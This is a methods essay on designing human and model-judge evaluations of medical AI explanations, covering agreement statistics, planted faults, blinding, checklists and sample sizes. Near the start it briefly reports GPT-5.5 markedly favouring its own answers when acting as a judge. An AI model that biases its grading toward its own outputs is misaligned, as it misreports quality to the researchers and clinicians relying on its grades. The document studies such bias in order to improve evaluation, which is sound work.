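Newer judges give mixed results. Neither the GRAND-ROUNDS team nor Bassett and colleagues found that judges systematically preferred their own model. But *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 markedly favored itself when it judged answers to clinicians' real questions. Its rankings had an average Kendall's tau of −0.200 with the specialists' rankings, compared with 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.8. The judges generally agreed with the specialists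 about which model was best, but not about the order of the rest.

### Three measures that can disagree

Studies of judges report correlation, raw agreement or a chance-corrected statistic such as kappa, and the choice can decide whether the judge looks good.

Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so it ignores a constant difference between them. Suppose physicians give 100 explanations scores spread evenly from 2 to 5, and a judge scores every explanation one point lower. The correlation is 1, the raw agreement is 0%, and kappa with quadratic weights is 0.71. This judge would rank models in the same order as the physicians but would be too strict in a study with a pass mark.

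This probably happened in the Johannesburg study, where the model panel scored about one point lower than the specialists on a five-point scale. For clinical reasoning, the model panel's rank correlation with the specialists was 0.66, compared with 0.31 for the second human panel. The gap was smaller by kappa, which penalises a constant difference: 0.40 for the model panel and 0.31 for the human panel. Bassett and colleagues later adjusted the model panel's scores to match the specialists' average, which moved all the scores towards the maximum of 5 and cut the difference between the best and worst models from 29% to 13%.

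*Beyond the Individual* (2026) relies on correlation alone to justify using its judge in large comparisons. On one set of cases, the judge's scores for models' clinical notes correlated with physicians' scores at 0.664 to 0.862. That is reasonable support for using it to compare models, but a judge that scored all of them far too generously could produce the same correlations.

Raw agreement has the opposite problem. In the orthopaedic study, a reviewer gave full marks to the reasoning behind 42 of GPT-5's 44 correct answers. A judge that passed all 44 without reading them would agree with the reviewer 95% of the time, but it would have a kappa of 0 and miss both faulty explanations.

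Judges do drift toward the most common scores. The GRAND-ROUNDS team trained a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, on a few physician-scored cases per task to make a judge called PrecepTron. When they left out a step that balanced high and low scores in the training examples, the judge's raw agreement on R-IDEA stayed about the same, but its weighted kappa fell from 0.72 to 0.51 because it had started giving mostly the most common scores. On the emergency cases, training raised raw agreement but lowered kappa from 0.68 to 0.60.

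### Why matching physicians doesn't prove a judge right

A judge can match physicians on all of these measures and still be unsafe to rely on. Suppose 100 of 1,000 explanations are faulty, 20 of them because they give a wrong drug dose. Each physician misjudges a random 10% of explanations. The judge accepts all 20 explanations with wrong doses and grades the rest correctly.

| | Raw agreement | Kappa |
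| --- | --- | --- |
| One physician with another | 82% | 0.39 |
| The judge with a physician | 88% | 0.50 |

By either statistic, the judge agrees with physicians more than they agree with one another. In this example it also makes far fewer mistakes, 20 compared with about 100 for each physician. But it passes all 20 wrong doses every time it runs, whereas two physicians grading independently would both miss a given wrong dose only 1% of the time. Physicians' random errors lower the agreement that a judge has to match, and can hide errors that the judge makes consistently.

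The physicians' standard can also be wrong, and a judge can copy its errors. Bassett and colleagues asked their most senior specialists to re-examine 20 cases in which the models and the first specialists had disagreed most. They report that this review favoured the models' diagnoses, so in some of these cases a judge that was right would have agreed less with the first specialists. Similarly, if clinicians score explanations of correct answers too leniently because they know the outcome, a judge trained on their scores will learn the same leniency.

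PrecepTron shows how closely a model can reproduce physicians' grading without testing whether their standard is sound. It reached the physicians' level of agreement on three of the five tasks and reproduced the main findings of five published studies without new human grading. Its developers state that it inherits the preferences and biases of the physicians whose scores it learned from. They then used it to grade GPT-5 on cases that were cut off early. Given only the first 50 tokens (about 40 words), GPT-5 scored at least 80% of the maximum on all four cases that use the 19-point rubric, though it couldn't have weighed evidence it hadn't received. The developers suggest that such rubrics may reward good guesses. If they do, a judge that applies them exactly as the physicians did will reward the same guesses.

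*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of the field, proposes that model judges handle routine grading and pass uncertain or high-stakes cases to experts. This requires a judge that signals when its grade is uncertain. Physicians in the German study could decline to grade an answer, and the typical physician did so for 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two judges closest to the physicians by kappa, graded all 19,000 answers. Researchers could instead send experts the explanations on which several judges disagree, but that wouldn't catch faults that all the judges miss.

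## How should a study of this kind be designed?

Suppose a team wants to know how often a current model's correct answers to medical exam questions come with faulty explanations. It recruits 15 clinicians to grade the explanations for 200 correct answers and sends each explanation to three of them, chosen at random. It also needs a way to check the clinicians, because a reported fault rate of 10% could mean that the explanations are good or that the graders missed most of the faults.

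### Questions and answers

The study should use questions the model can't have seen. Published exam questions often have published explanations, and a model trained on both could reproduce a sound explanation that it couldn't have written for a new case. Newly written questions are safest. An exam held after the model's training data ended is next best, provided the team switches off web search. The fault rate will apply only to questions like the ones chosen, so the team should decide at the start which specialties and levels of difficulty to cover.

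To get 200 right answers from a model with 95% accuracy, the team would need to ask about 211 questions. It asks each question once, with the same instructions, and keeps whatever the model writes, because choosing the best of several attempts would make the explanations look better than the ones users would get. It also records the model version, date and settings.

The 11 or so wrong answers don't count towards the result, but graders should still see them. If every answer were right, graders would soon notice, and hiding the answer key would be pointless. Eleven may be too few to stop graders from assuming that each answer is right, so the team could also have the model defend a wrong option on some spare questions.

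### Planted faults

To measure what graders miss, the team needs explanations whose quality it already knows. A separate panel of clinicians first confirms that 100 explanations of correct answers to extra questions are sound. Someone who won't be grading then puts one fault into each of 50 explanations and leaves the other 50 unchanged. For the digoxin case, they might change a sentence to say that low potassium protects against the drug's toxicity. For the pupil question, they might delete the sentence that rules out Argyll Robertson pupil. The edits should keep the length and style about the same.

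The graders' catch rate is the share of altered explanations they flag, and their false-alarm rate is the share of unaltered ones they flag. If graders often flag the same unaltered explanation, the panel should recheck it, because it may contain a real fault.

Jiang and colleagues' proposed rubric describes a similar method in C2-Faith, a general test of model judges. The test deliberately breaks or deletes steps in a piece of reasoning to see whether the judges notice. The method should work equally well for clinicians. The clinicians should know that some explanations contain planted faults, but not how many.

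### Hiding the source

Each clinician should see the explanations in a different random order and without the model's name. The comparison with GPT-5 in *MedGuideX* is a useful example because it also kept correctness fixed, using only 30 cases that both models had diagnosed correctly. Two physicians each judged 20 cases, with ten in common, for a total of 40 judgments on each quality. The order of the two explanations varied at random from case to case.

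| Quality | MedGuideX better | GPT-5 better | Same | Published win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faithfulness to the case evidence | 17 | 3 | 20 | 85% |
| Valid reasoning | 23 | 6 | 11 | 79% |
| Completeness | 36 | 3 | 1 | 92% |
| Clarity | 17 | 16 | 7 | 52% |

The win rates leave out ties. On faithfulness, which here means sticking to the facts of the case, the physicians preferred MedGuideX in 17 of 40 judgments (43%) and saw no difference in half. Excluding the ties gives a win rate of 85%, which is accurate but misleading on its own. The paper prints the counts in an appendix, which is good practice, but it doesn't report how much the physicians agreed on the ten shared cases.

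The physicians may have been able to tell the models apart even with the names hidden. In one example printed elsewhere in the paper, GPT-5's explanation is a few sentences long and MedGuideX's is a long paragraph. If the explanations in the 30 cases differed in length like this, the physicians could have learned to recognize each model, and length alone could explain much of the 36-to-3 result on completeness.

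Keeping correctness fixed also probably makes the cases easier than average, since it leaves only those that both MedGuideX and GPT-5 diagnosed correctly. On the full set, MedGuideX was right in only 41% of cases and GPT-5 in 55%. A language model graded the diagnoses, and a sample page from the questionnaire shows a response whose diagnosis differs from the official one. The page may be only an illustration, but a person should check every answer before it enters a study of correct answers, which is easy with multiple-choice questions.

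Some teams edit responses to make the model harder to recognise. *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility* (2026), a study of advice on bone stress injuries, removed each model's characteristic opening and closing phrases and its reference lists. Removing the phrases seems harmless, but removing the references prevents graders from assessing a part of the response that can be faulty. In the orthopaedic study, GPT-5's references were much worse than its reasoning. A better solution is to have a separate group grade the references.

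Editing can't disguise a model that writes very differently from the others. Chen and colleagues compared their trained anaesthesia model with the untrained version, which produced template text instead of a proper explanation in 10 of 40 cases. They acknowledge that this could have biased the grading.

### Grading without the key, then with it

For each question, clinicians first choose their own answer, then read the model's answer and explanation and grade the explanation. After they submit that grade, they see the correct option and grade the explanation again. They can then see a reference explanation and change their grade one last time. The researchers keep all the grades.

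Knowing that an answer is right can make graders lenient, as the experiment with Dutch supervisors suggests. The study can test for this with the planted faults. The explanations don't change, so if clinicians flag fewer faults after learning that the answers are right, the answer key has made them more lenient. The reference explanation may have the opposite effect by helping clinicians spot errors, so they should see it in a separate step.

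A clinician may also keep the first grade just to be consistent. To allow for this, the team could show the key from the start for a random quarter of the explanations and compare those grades with the rest.

The team should decide beforehand which grade to use for the main result. The final grade, which clinicians give after seeing the answer key, is probably the best choice, because without the key they may reject a sound explanation if they disagree with its conclusion.

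### Yes/no items or a scale

In *CheckEval*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) had 12 language models grade summaries and chatbot replies using checklists and rating scales. For the checklists, they divided broad qualities such as fluency into narrower ones and wrote yes/no questions about each. A text's score was the share of "yes" answers. Average agreement among the 12 models was 0.45 higher with the checklists.

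Jiang and colleagues caution in their review that this figure is raw agreement. That appears to be a mistake, because Lee and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders, and both correct for chance. Caution about raw agreement is still warranted in general. In an audit of 21 model judges cited in the review, raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa.

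The size of the improvement depends on the statistic. For chatbot replies, alpha rose from 0.06 to 0.45 compared with one common scale method, but kappa rose only from 0.34 to 0.45.

A bigger problem for our study is that the graders were models. When three people used the checklist to judge the relevance of 100 summaries, their kappa was 0.53. Lee and colleagues report that the people who originally rated this collection of summaries on a scale reached about 0.7. Those earlier raters were different people and judged more than relevance, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no reason to think that checklists make humans agree more. Lee and colleagues also warn that yes/no questions suit long texts less well, because one half may be good and the other bad.

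*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) found that checklists did not always improve even model judges' evaluations, and that the unhelpful items often overlapped with ones people had written. A checklist therefore needs testing even if an expert wrote it.

Yes/no items suit this study mainly because they record what was wrong. Clinicians could answer whether the explanation contains a false statement, an invented finding, or a step that doesn't follow, and whether it omits a step or alternative that matters. If they answer yes, they quote or describe the fault and say whether it could mislead a reader. An explanation counts as flagged if at least one of its faults could mislead a reader. A single 1-to-5 rating at the end takes a few seconds and allows rough comparison with older studies.

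### Training the graders

Clinicians should practise on explanations that won't appear in the study, discuss their differences and revise the guide. They should then practise on new explanations, because a second attempt at the same ones would mostly test whether they remember the discussion.

QUEST, a general framework for having people evaluate medical language models, includes a similar process. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with an imaginary hospital that gives evaluators two hours of training and a trial round of ten outputs. If the evaluators disagree, the team updates the guide, retrains them and repeats the evaluation until they reach consensus, for example a kappa of 0.7.

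A target kappa of 0.7 is unsuitable for explanations of right answers. In the earlier simulation, even careful graders had a kappa of only 0.42 when few explanations were faulty, so they could retrain indefinitely without reaching the target. If a team repeats the evaluation until kappa is high enough, the final kappa reflects the retraining more than the clinicians' independent judgment. The target makes more sense for a practice set in which about half the explanations have planted faults.

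If the guide still turns out to have a gap once grading has begun, Jiang and colleagues recommend keeping the original ratings and regrading every affected response under the new rules. To measure how well clinicians agree under the revised guide, the team then has to freeze it and test it on material nobody has scored.

### How many explanations and how many graders?

The usual 95% margin of error for a percentage is:

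margin = 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n]

Here p is the fault rate and n is the number of explanations. With a rate of 20% and 200 explanations, the margin is about 5.5 percentage points. Halving it would take 800 explanations.

The formula assumes that the explanations are a random sample and independent of one another, and that n is large enough for the errors to follow a bell curve. The last assumption fails when faults are rare. The Wilson interval is better suited to small percentages. For 9 faults in 200 (4.5%), it runs from 2.4% to 8.3%, which isn't symmetrical around 4.5%.

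Grades from the same clinician are not independent, because a strict grader lowers all of them. If each clinician grades m explanations, the margin of error grows by a factor of about √[1 + (m − 1)ρ], where ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between graders. This share was 2.4% in HealthBench. If ρ were the same here and one clinician graded all 200 explanations, the margin would grow from 5.5 to about 13 points. This is the main reason for recruiting 15 clinicians instead of three. Grades for several explanations of the same question would also be correlated, so the study asks each question only once.

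More graders per explanation make the score for each explanation more reliable. The formula given earlier for averaging graders' scores is called the Spearman-Brown formula. The previous section mentioned an intraclass correlation of 0.43 between clinicians. Starting from that figure, three graders give:

(3 × 0.43) / (1 + 2 × 0.43) = 0.69

By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average score from five graders has a reliability of 0.79, and from six, 0.82. The formula holds only if the graders are equally reliable and make independent errors, so it doesn't account for faults they all miss for the same reason. The new explanations must also vary in quality as much as those in the study that produced the single-grader figure of 0.43. Explanations of correct answers probably vary less, which would lower that figure. If it were 0.25, three graders would reach only 0.50 and five 0.63.

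With a fixed budget, it is usually better to grade more explanations with fewer graders each when estimating an overall rate, but more graders per explanation are better for deciding which individual explanations to fix or remove. Three graders per explanation is a compromise. The 200 main explanations and 100 check explanations then need 900 gradings, or 60 per clinician. At ten minutes each, that is ten hours per clinician, not counting the wrong answers or the second and third looks.

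### Votes before and after discussion

The three clinicians grade independently, then discuss any explanation on which they disagree. Whether discussion should settle every disagreement is disputed, so the team should publish the votes from both stages. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Clinicians who flagged it at first | Explanations | Judged faulty after discussion |
| --- | --- | --- |
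| None | 130 | 0 |
| One | 34 | 15 |
| Two | 20 | 19 |
| Three | 16 | 16 |
| **Total** | **200** | **50** |

Before discussion, the fault rate is 8% if all three clinicians must flag an explanation, 18% if a majority must, and 35% if one is enough. After discussion it is 25%, and 15 of the 50 explanations then judged faulty had at first been flagged by only one clinician. For each changed vote, the team should record whether someone pointed out an error that the others had missed or the group settled on a stricter or looser standard. The team should calculate kappa and the other agreement statistics from the first, independent votes.

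Clinicians need to discuss the explanations in the check set in the same way as the other explanations. Otherwise the catch rate will measure the judgment of one clinician working alone, while the fault rate will measure the judgment of a group.

### Correcting for what graders miss

Suppose that, after discussion, the clinicians flag 25% of the model's explanations. In the check set, they catch 60% of the planted faults and flag 10% of the sound explanations. If π is the true fault rate, the flagged share should be:

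0.25 = 0.60π + 0.10(1 − π)

Solving for π gives:

π = (0.25 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10) = 30%

A sample of 200 would then contain 60 faulty explanations, of which the clinicians caught 36. They also flagged 14 sound ones, making 50 flagged explanations in total. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The correction assumes that graders catch the model's own faults as often as the planted ones. If the planted faults are too obvious and graders catch only 45% of the model's, the corrected fault rate is 43% instead of 30%. It falls to 23% if the model's faults are easier to spot and graders catch 75% of them. The false-alarm rate matters at least as much, since raising it from 10% to 20% would cut the estimate from 30% to 12.5%. If the false-alarm rate is higher than the share of explanations flagged, the formula gives a negative fault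 rate, a sign that the check set doesn't resemble the real explanations.

The corrected figure is also less precise. The formula divides by 0.50, which doubles the margin from 6 points to 12. The catch and false-alarm rates are estimates from only 50 explanations each, which widens the margin further, to about 19 points. The true rate could therefore be anywhere from 11% to 49%. Grading thousands more of the model's explanations would reduce the margin only to about 14 points, because the check set would still be small.

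Better grading helps more. If clinicians caught 80% of faults and wrongly flagged 5% of sound explanations, the margin for the original 200 would be about 11 points. A team with spare money should probably spend it on training and a larger check set. It should also publish the uncorrected rate, because that rate doesn't depend on how realistic the planted faults were.

### QUEST and the reporting guidelines

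Tam and colleagues based QUEST on a review of 142 studies in which people evaluated medical language models. The name stands for the five things they want evaluators to consider: quality of information, understanding and reasoning, expression style, safety and harm, and trust. The framework has three phases:

- In the planning phase, the team defines the model's purpose, its users and what counts as success, then chooses the sample, the evaluators and the items they will score.
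- The second phase covers the evaluation itself, the agreement statistics and any retraining.
- Finally, the team combines the scores using a mean or median and compares them with automatic measures.

Tam and colleagues recommend at least 130 outputs and six evaluators for clinical decision support, and suggest 100 outputs and four evaluators for medical education. They based these numbers on the upper range of what earlier studies had used, not on a calculation of precision. At a fault rate of 20%, the margin of error is 6.9 percentage points with 130 outputs and 7.8 with 100, so these samples are reasonable minimums for estimating an overall rate but too small for comparing specialties. Their QUEST framework doesn't include planted faults or a correction for faults that evaluators miss.

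Most of the studies that Tam and colleagues reviewed fell short of these standards. Studies of decision support had a median of two evaluators and 22 outputs, and studies of medical exams or education had a median of three evaluators and 50 outputs. Only 41 of the 142 studies (29%) reported that evaluators didn't know the source of the responses, while 20 (14%) reported that they did and 80 (56%) didn't report either way. Tam and colleagues counted five studies that used Cohen's kappa and three that used an intraclass correlation. They couldn't tell whether evaluators had received adequate training, because so few studies described it.

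A study can use QUEST without covering all of it. The study of bone stress injuries used seven of its 17 dimensions, with five evaluators. *Accuracy and Knowledge Base Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o, Gemini-2.0-Flash, and DeepSeek-V3*, a 2026 study of answers about weight-loss surgery, reports that it did not assess expression style and considered safety only indirectly, through correctness. A study of exam explanations can sensibly leave out empathy, but it should include reasoning, since that is what it is meant to evaluate.

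A badly designed study can still follow reporting guidelines, because they cover what authors should disclose. Tam and colleagues found that several guidelines for medical AI, including CONSORT-AI for clinical trials, did not specifically cover human evaluation of language models. Two guidelines published in 2025 deal with language models directly. TRIPOD-LLM covers their use in health research generally, and CHART covers studies of chatbots that give health advice. Under both, authors should report details such as the model version, the prompts and how they assessed the output. Tam and colleagues' literature search ended in February 2024, so their figures can't show whether reporting has improved since these guidelines appeared.
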